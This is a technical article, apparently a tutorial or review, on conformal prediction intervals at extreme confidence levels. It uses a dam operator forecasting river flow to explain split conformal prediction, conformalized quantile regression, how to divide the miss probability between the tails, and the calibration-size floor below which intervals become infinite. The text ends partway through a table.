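# Conformal prediction intervals for extreme quantiles of black-box models

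## How conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error around a model's prediction. It works with any predictive model, from a straight-line fit to a large neural network, because it treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs and assuming nothing about how it works. The user measures the model's errors on cases it did not see in training and ranks those errors by size. The ranking determines how wide the interval around the next prediction must be to contain the next outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The data need not follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

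In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) traces the idea to conversations with Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the summer of 1996. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published an early form in *Learning by Transduction* (1998) that attached a measure of confidence to the output of one kind of classifier. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002) introduced split conformal prediction, the version most widely used today, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* to reduce computing time.

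Suppose that each evening a dam operator receives a forecast of the next day's river flow in cubic metres per second. A machine-learning model produces the forecast from rainfall, temperature and upstream gauge readings. The operator cannot look inside the model, but has the forecast and the measured flow for each of 999 days that the developers kept out of training.

A single forecast of tomorrow's river flow is a poor basis for running a dam. If the forecast is 200 and only 120 arrives, the operator has released a little water that was worth keeping. If 320 arrives, the reservoir may not have room for it, and the surplus will spill downstream. The operator therefore wants an upper bound that the flow will almost never exceed. *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026) calls for a range of plausible outcomes as well as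 an expected one for decisions such as reservoir management and flood mitigation. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025), which forecasts river flow one day ahead, adds that regulators often require very high confidence for events of this kind, and the law sometimes does too.

A ceiling at 90% confidence is far too low for a dam, since the river would exceed it about 36 days a year. But it is a good level for learning the method, because 999 days contain plenty of errors of the relevant size.

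### Quantiles, intervals and heavy tails

The 90% quantile of a quantity is the value it stays at or below with probability 90%. In a list of 1,000 different numbers, it is the 900th smallest. A prediction interval is a range, computed before the outcome is known, that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The permitted chance that the outcome falls outside the interval is the miss probability, α, and 1−α is the confidence level. The operator's interval runs from zero flow up to the ceiling, and only the upper end matters.

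How fast the ceiling must rise as α shrinks depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that holds its rare large values. In a heavy tail, the tail index ξ is positive, and each halving of the chance of exceedance multiplies the quantile by about 2^ξ, far enough into the tail. Suppose the forecast falls short by more than 100 cubic metres per second on one day in 1,000. The shortfall exceeded on one day in 10,000 is then about 160 if ξ = 0.2 and about 316 if ξ = 0.5. An exponential distribution has ξ = 0, and each halving adds a fixed amount to the quantile. If ξ is negative, the values have an upper bound.

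At the 90% level, the operator can estimate the quantile directly from the recorded errors, whatever the value of ξ, because about a hundred of those errors lie beyond it.

### The procedure, step by step

Split conformal prediction takes its name from the division of the data into one part for training and another for measuring errors.

1. The developers train the model on the first part and then leave it alone. The second part is the calibration set, of size n_c, here 999 days.
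2. The operator gives each calibration day a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly the outcome disagrees with the model's prediction. For a ceiling, a natural score is the measured flow minus the forecast. It is large when much more water came than the model predicted, and negative when less came.
3. The operator sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one with rank ⌈(n_c+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For α = 0.1 this is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the operator takes the 900th smallest of the 999 scores.
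4. The operator adds that score to tomorrow's forecast. If the 900th smallest score is 45 and the forecast is 200, the ceiling is 245.

More generally, the interval contains every possible outcome whose score would be no larger than the chosen score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) begins with a different score, the size of the error regardless of its sign. With that score, the same four steps give a two-sided interval, the forecast plus or minus a fixed margin.

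The "+1" in the rank looks like a technicality, but in small samples it matters a good deal. With ten calibration days, the plain 90% quantile of the errors is the ninth smallest, and tomorrow's error stays at or below the ninth of ten with probability 9/11, or 82%. The formula gives ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10 instead, which raises the probability to 10/11, or 91%. (For α below 1/(n_c+1) the formula points to a score beyond the largest one on record, and the ceiling becomes infinite.)

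### Why ranks are enough

The guarantee needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and test points is equally likely. For example, suppose a clerk draws 1,000 days at random from a long archive and covers up the measured flow on one of them, also chosen at random. The days are exchangeable because nothing distinguishes the covered day from the other 999. They are not independent, because the clerk cannot draw the same day twice. Exchangeability is therefore weaker than the usual statistical assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution.

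Real river levels fit even the weaker condition, exchangeability, badly. High water today makes high water tomorrow more likely, and tomorrow's level is never a random draw from the past record. Vovk recounts that Leibniz raised a similar objection in letters to Jacob Bernoulli, arguing that probabilities change because their causes do. The proof that follows nevertheless assumes that the days are exchangeable.

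Tomorrow's score, still unknown, and the 999 calibration scores make 1,000 scores, which we assume for now are all different. The days are exchangeable, the model is fixed, and the operator scores every day by the same formula, so the scores are exchangeable too. Tomorrow's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, with probability 1/1,000 for each.

The river exceeds the ceiling exactly when tomorrow's score is larger than the 900th smallest calibration score, so that its rank among the 1,000 scores, counting from the smallest, is 901 or higher. The chance that it has one of these 100 ranks is 100/1,000, which is the 10% the operator allowed.

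The same argument works for other numbers. If k is the rank from step 3, tomorrow's outcome falls inside the interval with probability k/(n_c+1). Because k is (n_c+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is never less than 1−α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n_c+1), so the intervals do not cover the outcome much more often than the user asked. Equal scores can only raise the probability.

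Papadopoulos and colleagues prove the same thing by treating the data as if they were generated in two stages. The first stage produces the full set of examples in no particular order, and the second shuffles them to decide which one comes last, as tomorrow's example. The second stage alone is enough for the guarantee because the shuffle gives each example the same chance of coming last, whatever mix of ordinary days and record floods the set contains.

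*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the method as a series of statistical tests. For each possible flow tomorrow, the operator tests whether the 1,000 days, with that flow filled in, could plausibly be in random order. The operator computes the share of the 1,000 scores that are at least as large as tomorrow's, and excludes the flow as too unusual if this share is 10% or less. The remaining flows form the interval.

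The guarantee holds even if the model is biased, overfitted or wrong, because the proof uses no property of the model. Accuracy matters because it makes the interval narrow enough to be useful. A model that forecast 200 every day would still get a valid ceiling, but a very high one, because its errors in the flood season would push up the 900th score.

The operator needs to settle on the model before anyone looks at the calibration days. A model usually does better on the days it trained on, so scores from those days would be too small and the ceiling too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a subtler mistake as an exercise. If the operator has two models and keeps the one with the smaller errors on the calibration set, the guarantee no longer holds, because the operator chose the model using errors from those 999 days but not tomorrow's.

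### What the 90% averages over

The rank argument proves marginal coverage, which is the chance that the interval contains the outcome, averaged over everything random. As Tibshirani and colleagues note, that includes the calibration data as well as the test case. But the operator has only one calibration set. If its 999 days happened to hold few large errors, the 900th score is too small, and the river will exceed the ceiling more often than one day in ten for as long as the operator uses that set.

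If the days are independent draws from one distribution, the ceiling's long-run coverage varies between calibration sets of 999 days according to a beta distribution with parameters 900 and 100. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is just under one percentage point. About nineteen in twenty operators, each with their own 999 days, would have a true coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 days, the standard deviation would be three points. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use roughly the 915th score instead of the 900th, which raises the ceiling slightly.

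The guarantee also averages over test cases, which can hide large differences in coverage between them. Suppose four days in five are dry and the ceiling holds on 99% of them, but it holds on only 54% of the remaining days, which fall in the snowmelt season. Overall coverage is 90%, so the guarantee is met. The operator would like conditional coverage, which means the same chance for any fixed value of the inputs, such as 90% on a dry day in August and 90% after a week of rain on melting snow. Split conformal prediction does not provide this, and, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts, no method can do so in general without assumptions about the distribution.

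### Versions that retrain the model

The model can't learn from the 999 days held back. The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, avoids this loss by using every day for both training and measuring errors. To decide whether a flow of 245 belongs in tomorrow's interval, the user adds tomorrow to the data as if its flow had been 245, retrains the model, and checks whether tomorrow's error is unusually large among all the errors. The user then repeats this for 246, and so on. A year of daily forecasts with 500 candidate flows each would take 182,500 training runs, while the split version takes one.

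*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) describes the choice between splitting the data and retraining the model as a trade-off between interval length and computing time. Splitting can lengthen the intervals only slightly. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared their split method with two earlier retraining methods on Boston house prices. Its 90% intervals were narrower than those of one method, with an average width of $10,800 against $12,400, and wider than those of the other, with a median width of $9,500 against $7,500.

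Methods based on cross-validation fall in between. The jackknife+ retrains the model once for each data point, leaving that point out and measuring the error on it. According to *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), the number of training runs does not depend on how many forecasts follow. CV+, a related method, leaves out a block of points at a time, so ten blocks require ten runs. Both methods give up part of the coverage guarantee. For the jackknife+, the worst-case coverage at a nominal 90% is 80%, although *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes its coverage in practice as generally close to the target.

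These methods don't help someone who cannot retrain the model. The dam operator sees only forecasts and flows, so the split version is the only option.

### The choice of score

Any score gives marginal coverage, but some give much better intervals than others. Using the plain error as the score adds the same margin to every forecast. The margin of 45 cubic metres per second is too wide in a drought, when the model is rarely off by as much as five, and too narrow in the snowmelt season, when it is often off by a hundred. The upper limit can therefore hold on nearly all dry days but on little more than half of the wet ones.

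In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues addressed this problem by training a second model to predict the size of the first model's error, then dividing each error by that prediction before ranking. The same score then gives a wider interval where the first model tends to be less accurate. They tested the method on simulated data from a chain of banks, predicting the share of customers who leave because the queues are full, which ranged from 0 to 0.7. At 95% confidence, the median interval width fell from 0.39 to 0.28. On a second data set, about computer processor load, it fell less, from 11.8 to 10.7 percentage points.

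Tibshirani and colleagues prove that, among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data, the one with the smallest sets on average is a conformal method whose score is one divided by the probability density of the outcome given the inputs. To use this score, the operator would need to know how likely every possible flow is under tomorrow's exact conditions. Nobody knows that for a real river, so the score has to come from an estimate, and the quality of the intervals depends on how good the estimate is.

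## Conformalized quantile regression and the division of errors between the tails

The dam operator can form a 90% interval for tomorrow's flow from two numbers, without knowing the full distribution. Under tomorrow's conditions, the river has a 5% chance of falling below the first number and a 5% chance of exceeding the second. Quantile regression trains a model to predict such numbers from the inputs. The predictions are imperfect, so conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019), corrects them with a calibration set.

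### Training a model to predict a quantile

Most regression models predict the average outcome, because they are trained to minimise squared error. Quantile regression replaces the squared error with a lopsided penalty called the quantile loss or pinball loss. If the model predicts q for the quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, the loss is τ(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below.

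At level 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the prediction is too low and 0.05 for each unit by which it is too high. If the flow is 300 cubic metres per second, a prediction of 280 has a loss of 19 and a prediction of 320 has a loss of 1, though both are off by 20.

The prediction with the lowest average loss is the 95% quantile. If the flow exceeds the prediction on 10% of days with the same weather, raising the prediction by one unit lowers the loss by 0.95 on those days and raises it by 0.05 on the other 90%. Averaged over all the days, the decrease is 0.095 and the increase is 0.045, so a higher prediction reduces the average loss. If the flow exceeds the prediction on only 2% of the days, the decrease is 0.019 and the increase is 0.049, so a lower prediction is better. The decrease and increase are equal when the flow exceeds the prediction on 5% of the days, which is the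 case at the 95% quantile.

The predicted 5% and 95% quantiles form a band that should contain 90% of outcomes and is wider where outcomes vary more. If both quantiles were exactly right for every input, the band would also have conditional coverage. But the predictions aren't guaranteed to be right, and they tend to be worst at levels close to 1. Romano and colleagues cite earlier experiments with quantile neural networks in which the actual coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

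### Widening and narrowing the band

Suppose the developers of the river model now send the operator a predicted 5% quantile and a predicted 95% quantile for each day, instead of a single forecast. The CQR score of an outcome y is

max{lower quantile − y, y − upper quantile}.

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearest edge of the band, positive if the outcome lies outside the band and negative if it lies inside. For a band from 150 to 260, a flow of 290 scores 30, a flow of 140 scores 10, and a flow of 250 scores −10.

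The rest is ordinary split conformal prediction. The operator takes the 900th smallest of the 999 calibration scores and moves both edges of tomorrow's band outward by that amount.

Suppose the predicted band contained the flow on only 840 of the 999 calibration days. Those 840 days have scores of zero or less, so the 900th smallest score is positive, say 12. Tomorrow's band of 150 to 260 then widens by 12 on each side, to 138 to 272. Widening the bands for the calibration days by the same amount would have captured the flow on 60 more days.

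Suppose instead that the predicted band was too wide and contained the flow on 950 calibration days. The 900th smallest score is then negative, say −8. Moving each edge outward by −8 means moving it inward by 8, so the band narrows to 158 to 252. The adjusted band contains the flow on 50 fewer calibration days, which leaves the 900 that the operator needs.

The coverage guarantee is the same as before, because the rank argument does not depend on the choice of score.

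The band adapts to the inputs only through the quantile model, because the correction is a single number for all days. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), a study of fast models that stand in for slow calculations, notes that the bulk of the calibration data, where the model is usually accurate, determines this number. A correction of 12 might suit most of the year but be far too small in the snowmelt season. A negative correction can also leave no interval at all. If the band on a dry day runs from 6 to 20, a correction of −8 moves the lower edge up to 14 and the upper edge down to 12.

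### The 2019 benchmark

Romano and colleagues compared CQR with the two kinds of interval from the previous section, fixed-width intervals and intervals scaled by a predicted error size. They first used simulated data in which the spread of the outcomes varied with the input. At a target coverage of 90%, the average length was 2.91 for fixed-width intervals, 2.86 for scaled ones and 1.99 for CQR. All three covered between 91% and 92% of the test outcomes.

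They then ran 2,200 experiments on eleven standard data sets. Three came from a survey of medical spending, two from counts of Facebook comments, and one each from data on blog posts, protein structure, bicycle hire, crime in American communities, pupils' achievement in Tennessee and the strength of concrete. They split each data set at random 20 times, using 40% for training, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing. They divided the outcomes by their mean absolute value, so an interval of length 1.40 is 1.4 times that mean.

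| Method | Average length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width, ridge regression | 3.07 | 90.08% |
| Fixed width, random forest | 2.24 | 90.00% |
| Fixed width, neural network | 2.20 | 89.95% |
| Scaled width, ridge regression | 2.93 | 90.14% |
| Scaled width, random forest | 1.82 | 89.99% |
| Scaled width, neural network | 1.79 | 90.02% |
| CQR, random forest | 1.40 | 90.34% |
| CQR, neural network | 1.40 | 90.02% |
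| Quantile random forest, uncorrected | 2.21 | 92.62% |
| Quantile neural network, uncorrected | 1.50 | 88.87% |

With a neural network, CQR intervals were 36% shorter than fixed-width ones and 22% shorter than scaled ones. CQR had the shortest intervals on ten of the eleven data sets.

Romano and colleagues attribute the gap between CQR and scaled intervals to how the scaling model is trained. It learns from the first model's errors on the training data, which that model was fitted to minimize. A neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, and the remaining errors are then a poor guide to its errors on new cases. CQR avoids this step by predicting the quantiles of the outcome directly. Quantile networks can also overfit, though, and the uncorrected ones in the table fell short of 90% coverage.

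More surprisingly, CQR also produced shorter intervals than the uncorrected quantile models, even though those models trained on all the non-test data. This is partly because CQR can narrow a band that is too wide. But the comparison was a little uneven, since the researchers tuned the quantile levels of the CQR forests by cross-validation and left the uncorrected forests at 5% and 95%.

A follow-up paper, *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019), proved that CQR intervals become as efficient as possible in large samples, under some additional assumptions. Another way of combining conformal prediction with quantile regression had the same property, but CQR typically gave tighter intervals on real and simulated data. *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares* (Allain, Da Veiga and Staber, 2026) lists two practical drawbacks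 of CQR: quantile regression is difficult with little data or many inputs, and high-stakes decision-makers usually prefer a single best estimate with an interval around it.

All of these experiments used a 90% target, where the calibration set has many scores above and below the one used to set the interval, so they provide no evidence about intervals at 99.9%.

### An upper limit on its own

The dam operator is mainly worried about high water and can drop the lower bound. Pasche and colleagues use the one-sided score y − Q(x), where y is the observed outcome and Q(x) is the predicted quantile at level 1 − α for inputs x. The interval runs from the smallest possible outcome up to Q(x) plus the calibrated correction. For a 90% upper bound, the model has to predict the 90% quantile, because the whole 10% of allowed errors is for flows above the bound.

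Suppose the predicted 90% quantile is 290 on a day of melting snow and 14 on a dry day in August, and the 900th smallest score is 6. Adding 6 to each quantile gives upper bounds of 296 and 20, whereas the fixed margin of 45 suited neither kind of day.

### Calibrating each end separately

For a two-sided band, the CQR guarantee limits the combined rate of misses above and below the band. A 90% band therefore meets the guarantee even if the flow rises above it on one day in ten and never falls below it. This serves the operator poorly, because high water is their main concern.

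Misses are likely to be lopsided when the quantile model is wrong on only one side. *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (2026) describes this problem for models that estimate physical dimensions from street photographs. If a model consistently overestimates or underestimates a dimension, most misses fall on one side of the interval. The shared correction then moves both edges outward by the same amount, so the edge that was already in the right place ends up too far out.

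Allain and colleagues trace the remedy to Linusson and colleagues, who calibrated the two ends separately in 2014. The operator makes two lists of scores, lower quantile − y and y − upper quantile, and chooses a miss probability for each end. If both probabilities are 5%, the operator corrects each end by the 950th smallest score in its own list. The rank argument applies to each list, so the flow falls below the interval with probability at most 5% and rises above it with probability at most 5%, for a total of at most 10%. *With Malice Towards None* (2019), which calibrates intervals separately for different groups of people, recommends calibrating the two ends separately for some applications when the scores are highly skewed.

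Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, compared the common CQR score with separate calibration of the two tails in simulations with 3,000 observations, 500 repetitions and a target of 90% coverage. When outcomes came from a heavy-tailed distribution with a long lower tail, the common score left about 8.9% of outcomes below the interval and almost none above it. Separate calibration changed the misses to 4.6% below and 3.1% above, and made the interval 13% longer on average. When the distribution was symmetric, the two methods' intervals differed in length by less than 1%. The quantiles came from a model that assumed bell-shaped errors, so the skewed case shows what happens when the quantile model has the wrong shape, and separate calibration would have less to correct with a better model.

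Cuonzo and Deliu also tried replacing negative scores with zero, so that a correction can never move an edge inward. On the skewed data, the upper edge stayed so high that no outcome exceeded it, and the average interval was 22% longer than with signed scores.

The financial example used daily returns of three exchange-traded funds, with a version of the method that adjusts to changing markets. The target was for 10% of returns to fall below the lower limit. More than 10% did so when two-sided intervals were calibrated with a common score, and the separately calibrated limits came closest to the target.

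Calibrating the two ends separately usually makes the intervals longer, because each end has to meet its own target and spare coverage at one end cannot make up for a shortage at the other. In the 2019 benchmark, it raised the average length for CQR with neural networks from 1.40 to 1.58, with coverage about the same. Allain and colleagues note that when the errors are symmetric, separate calibration also wastes information, because errors on one side could help to estimate the other. Their method adds a penalty that pulls the two sides of the band towards symmetry, and sets the penalty's strength from the data.

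### What an equal division costs

Sometimes a regulator sets the permitted chance of a miss at each end of the interval, but often the user sets only the total, α, and splits it equally by habit. In *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, Wang (2026) worked out how this split affects the length of an interval whose ends are calibrated separately.

Let c be the fraction of α that goes to the upper tail. The outcome may then exceed the upper end with probability cα and fall below the lower end with probability (1−c)α. The rule for halving the chance of exceedance in a heavy tail extends to any fraction: multiplying the chance by c multiplies the quantile by about c^(−ξ). The upper end therefore lies about c^(−ξ) times as far out as it would if the upper tail had all of α. The same holds for the lower end with 1−c in place of c. If γ is the size of the lower tail relative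 to the upper one, the length of the interval approaches

c^(−ξ) + γ(1−c)^(−ξ),

measured in units of the upper quantile at miss probability α. The limit applies as α shrinks, provided that the data grow fast enough to leave more and more observations beyond each end.

For a quantity that cannot fall below zero, such as a river's flow or the cost of an accident, the lower tail hardly matters and γ is 0. Only c^(−ξ) is left. It is smallest when c = 1, where it equals 1, and an equal division makes it 2^ξ. The interval is then 15% too long if ξ = 0.2, 41% too long if ξ = 0.5, and twice as long as it needs to be if ξ = 1. (In practice c stays just below 1, because a finite lower end needs a miss probability of at least 1/(n_c+1).)

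If both tails are heavy, giving either one too little of α pushes its end of the interval far out. Setting the derivative of the length to zero gives the best fraction for the upper tail, c = 1/(1 + γ^(1/(ξ+1))). An equal division is therefore best exactly when the two tails have the same scale (γ = 1). With ξ = 0.5 and a lower tail one tenth the size of the upper, the best division gives 82% of α to the upper tail, and an equal division makes the interval 16% longer than necessary.

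The formula applies only when ξ is positive. For lighter tails, such as the exponential or the lognormal, Wang shows that the relative increase in length from an equal division shrinks to zero as α does, but it can shrink slowly. A standard lognormal variable exceeds 10.2 with probability 1% and 13.1 with probability 0.5%, so at α = 1% an equal division still makes the interval about 28% longer.

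Users seldom know ξ or γ, and Wang's rule for choosing c does not require them. The user sets aside some cases, tries many values of c on them, and keeps the one whose predicted bands are narrowest on average. This choice does not use the calibration data, so the guarantee at each end still holds. Wang proves that, for heavy upper tails, the rule reaches the best limit among all choices of c made without the calibration data.

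However, a shorter interval is not always better. Moving α to the upper tail shortens the interval by letting the outcome exceed the upper end more often. With α = 10%, the equal division allows the river to exceed the upper end on 5% of days, while the shortest interval allows it on nearly 10%. Wang therefore limits the rule to cases where only the total miss probability matters, and says that miss probabilities prescribed for each end should stay as they are.

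### Wang's simulations and applications

Wang's simulation results closely matched the formula. The simulations used six distributions, miss probabilities from 5% down to 0.2%, and up to 50,000 observations each for fitting and calibration. In two distributions with a dominant upper tail, equal-division intervals approached 2 times (ξ = 1) and 2.8 times (ξ = 1.5) the length of the rule's intervals. In a third distribution, both tails had ξ = 1 and the lower tail was twice the size of the upper. The rule's median choice of c there was close to 0.414, the best value under the formula.

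On that third distribution, a poor division of α also made the intervals far longer. At α = 1%, the median length was 6.02 with the rule and 6.23 with an equal division, but 2,840 when nearly all of α went to the upper tail.

A single value of c can also fail when the data mix different groups. If one group has a heavy upper tail and another has a heavy lower tail with the same ξ, any common division makes the intervals for at least one group 2^ξ or more times the best length in the limit. An equal division achieves this minimum. In Wang's simulation with ξ = 1, the worse-off group's intervals were about twice the best length under both the equal division and the rule. Only a separate division for each group removed the excess.

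Wang then applied the rule to two real datasets with long upper tails. The first contains the total claims on 24,944 French motor insurance policies with at least one claim. The second contains the final sizes of 72,685 wildfires in the contiguous United States, with a median of 0.35 acres and a 99.9% quantile of 22,957 acres. Quantile regression forests predicted the quantiles of claims from details of the driver and vehicle, and those of fire size from conditions at or near the fire's discovery. The table gives averages over 20 random splits of the data at a target of 95%, except for length, which is given as the median ratio to the length of the equal-division interval.

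| Data | Method | Coverage | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor claims | Wang's rule | 95.07% | 0.02% | 4.91% | 0.605 |
| Motor claims | Equal division | 95.00% | 2.46% | 2.53% | 1 |
| Motor claims | CQR, common score | 94.96% | 2.09% | 2.95% | 0.923 |
| Wildfires | Wang's rule | 95.37% | 0.00% | 4.62% | 0.416 |
| Wildfires | Equal division | 97.69% | 0.41% | 1.90% | 1 |
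| Wildfires | CQR, common score | 96.79% | 0.41% | 2.80% | 1.000 |

In both cases the rule assigned as much of α as possible to the upper tail. The intervals were about 40% shorter for the claims and 58% shorter for the fires. At other targets between 90% and 99.5%, they were 39–50% shorter for the claims and 48–62% shorter for the fires.

Wang also tested distributional conformal prediction, which uses an estimate of the outcome's whole distribution. Its intervals were nearly as short at the 95% target, with relative lengths of 0.620 and 0.447. But some were infinite, including 41.6% of those for motor claims at the 99.5% target.

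The claims give a cleaner comparison of length, because all the methods covered close to 95% of them. For the fires, the equal-division intervals covered 97.7%, so part of their extra length came from exceeding the target coverage. Many fires have the same recorded size, which produces tied scores and tends to push coverage above the target. Wang's separate corrections tend to do the same, because they can widen a band but never narrow it.

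The shorter intervals also missed more of the large outcomes. The share of claims above the upper limit rose from 2.5% to 4.9%, and the share of fires above it rose from 1.9% to 4.6%. A fire service that planned for the upper limit would find it too low more than twice as often. If only large fires matter, it is safer to choose the permitted chance of exceeding the upper limit in advance and leave out the lower limit.

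## Why too few calibration points give an infinite interval

The dam operator's 999 calibration days were more than enough for a 90% ceiling. As the confidence level rises, only the rank of the chosen score increases. At 99%, the operator takes the 990th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. At 99.9%, the rank is 999, which is the largest error on record. At 99.99%, the formula gives 999.9, which rounds up to 1,000, but there are only 999 scores.

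Pasche and colleagues explain that, by convention, the missing score counts as infinite. The ceiling is then infinite every day, whatever the forecast. The guarantee still holds because the interval contains every possible flow, including tomorrow's, but the operator learns nothing from it.

Using the largest score instead would give only a 99.9% ceiling, because tomorrow's score exceeds all 999 calibration scores with probability 1/1,000. The river would exceed that ceiling ten times as often as a 99.99% ceiling allows.

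### The smallest miss probability

The limit is finite only if the rank is at most n_c. That requires (n_c+1)(1−α) ≤ n_c, which rearranges to

α ≥ 1/(n_c+1).

Below this floor, the calibration set contains on average fewer than one score beyond the target quantile. Pasche and colleagues call such a confidence level extreme. A better model makes the errors smaller but does not lower the floor, which depends only on the number of calibration points. CQR with its common score has the same floor, 1/(n_c+1).

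Full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate outcome, helps only a little. Hong and Nasreddine (2026) give a short proof in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* that it also gives an infinite interval when α is too small. The method excludes a candidate flow only if the share of scores at least as large as the candidate's own is α or less. That share includes the candidate's own score, so it is never below 1/(n+1), where n is the number of past days, and a smaller α cannot exclude any flow. With 1,998 past days, the smallest α that can give a finite interval is 1/1,999 for full conformal prediction and 1/1,000 for an equal split.

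Calibrating the two ends of an interval separately doubles the smallest α that allows a finite interval, because each end needs a miss probability of at least 1/(n_c+1). Wang notes that when α is below 2/(n_c+1), no split of α between the tails makes both ends finite. With 999 days and α = 0.1%, an equal split leaves 0.05% for each end. The formula then requires the 1,000th score in each list of 999, so the interval is infinite in both directions.

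| Confidence level | Points needed for one limit | As a daily record | Points needed for two separate ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 3 months | 199 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2.7 years | 1,999 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 27 years | 19,999 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 | 274 years | 199,999 |

These days are only for calibration, and the developers need other days to train the model. Pasche and colleagues point out that calibration sets therefore tend to be small, so even fairly moderate levels can be extreme.

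Dividing the data into groups makes the shortage worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version of the method that guarantees the chosen coverage within each group by ranking only that group's scores. If 200 of the 999 days fall in the snowmelt season, the smallest miss probability that a finite ceiling can guarantee for that season is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so the operator could not get a finite 99.9% ceiling for the season when floods are most likely.

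### Why no other rule does better

Without an assumption about the distribution, replacing ranking with a more elaborate rule does not avoid the floor. For example, the operator could add twice the largest score to the forecast instead of the largest score itself, which would give a higher ceiling but not a better guarantee.

For example, suppose each day's score is drawn at random from the first K numbers in the sequence 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, where each number is three times the one before. If tomorrow's score is larger than every calibration score, it is at least three times the largest of them. It therefore also exceeds a limit of twice the largest calibration score, so doubling the limit prevents none of these misses.

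Any deterministic rule that always turns n_c scores into a finite limit fails on a similar list. The list starts with any number a₁. The only possible sample from a₁ alone is a₁ repeated n_c times, so the rule gives one limit. The second number, a₂, is any number above both a₁ and that limit. The numbers a₁ and a₂ can form 2^(n_c) different samples, so the rule gives at most that many limits, and some number a₃ is larger than all of them. Continuing in this way produces a list in which each number is above every limit the rule gives for samples from the earlier numbers.

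Now draw the calibration scores and the test score independently, with each of the first K numbers equally likely. Whenever the test score is strictly the largest, all the calibration scores come from earlier in the list, so the limit is below the test score and the interval misses. The probability of this is

(1/K) × [(0/K)^(n_c) + (1/K)^(n_c) + … + ((K−1)/K)^(n_c)].

Each term is the chance that the test score is a particular number on the list and all n_c calibration scores come before it. As K grows, the sum approaches the area under the curve x^(n_c) between 0 and 1, which is 1/(n_c+1). For any α below the floor, a long enough list therefore makes the rule's miss rate exceed α. With 999 calibration days and K = 10,000, the rule misses at least 0.095% of the time, more than nine times the 0.01% that a 99.99% ceiling allows.

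Using the weather inputs would not give the rule a distribution-free guarantee, because such a guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including one in which all days have the same inputs.

For distribution-free rules that ignore the order of the calibration data, a lemma in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook implies that the interval below the floor is infinite on every data set, not only on contrived ones. The lemma states that if each of any n_c+1 data points is left out in turn and the rule is applied to the rest, the rule must cover at least a fraction 1−α of the points left out. Below the floor, 1/(n_c+1) is greater than α, so the rule cannot miss even one point. Since the point left out could have had any value, the interval must contain every value. The textbook also uses the lemma to prove that every such rule is a form of full conformal prediction.

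Tibshirani and colleagues extend that result to rules that depend on the order of the data. Such a rule may miss on at most a share α of all possible orderings, so below the floor it can still sometimes give a finite limit. A rule that uses a random choice can do the same. Each evening, the operator could roll a ten-sided die, use the largest score if it shows a one, and otherwise declare an infinite ceiling. The chance of a miss is 1/10 × 1/1,000, exactly the permitted 0.01%. But the ceiling would be infinite, and therefore useless, on about nine evenings out of ten, and on the rest it would be the ordinary 99.9% ceiling.

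The argument shows that a finite limit below the floor requires an assumption that rules out distributions like those in the proof. No real river has such a distribution. For the doubling rule with K = 10,000, the largest number on the list has more than 4,700 digits.

A known upper bound on the outcome is one such assumption, though it may give a very wide interval. An assumption about the tail can give a narrower one. If the scores follow an exact power law, doubling the largest of 999 scores reduces the average chance of a miss from 0.1% to 0.003% when ξ = 0.2, to 0.025% when ξ = 0.5, and to 0.05% when ξ = 1. Doubling is therefore enough for a 99.99% ceiling in the first case but not in the other two. Extreme value theory can get past the floor by estimating ξ from the data and extrapolating.

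### Just above the floor

With 999 days of calibration data, a 99.9% upper bound is finite. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but the sets differ greatly at this level.

If the days are independent draws from one distribution, the coverage again follows a beta distribution. Its parameters are k and n_c+1−k, where k is the rank of the chosen score, so here they are 999 and 1. The probability that the largest score gives a true coverage below x is x^999, because all 999 scores must fall below the true x quantile.

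The true miss rate is therefore above the 0.1% target in 37% of calibration sets, above 0.2% in 13.5% (0.998^999), and above 0.3% in 5%. With a set from that last 5%, an operator would see the river exceed the ceiling about every 11 months or more often, instead of once every 2.7 years. The operator cannot tell from the 999 scores alone which kind of set they have.

At lower confidence levels, more scores lie beyond the chosen one, and the miss rate varies less between calibration sets. The table shows the range for the middle 90% of calibration sets of 999 days. The last column compares the chosen score with the quantile it estimates, assuming that the scores follow an exact power law with ξ = 0.5.

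| Confidence level | Score used | True miss rate | Chosen score ÷ true quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
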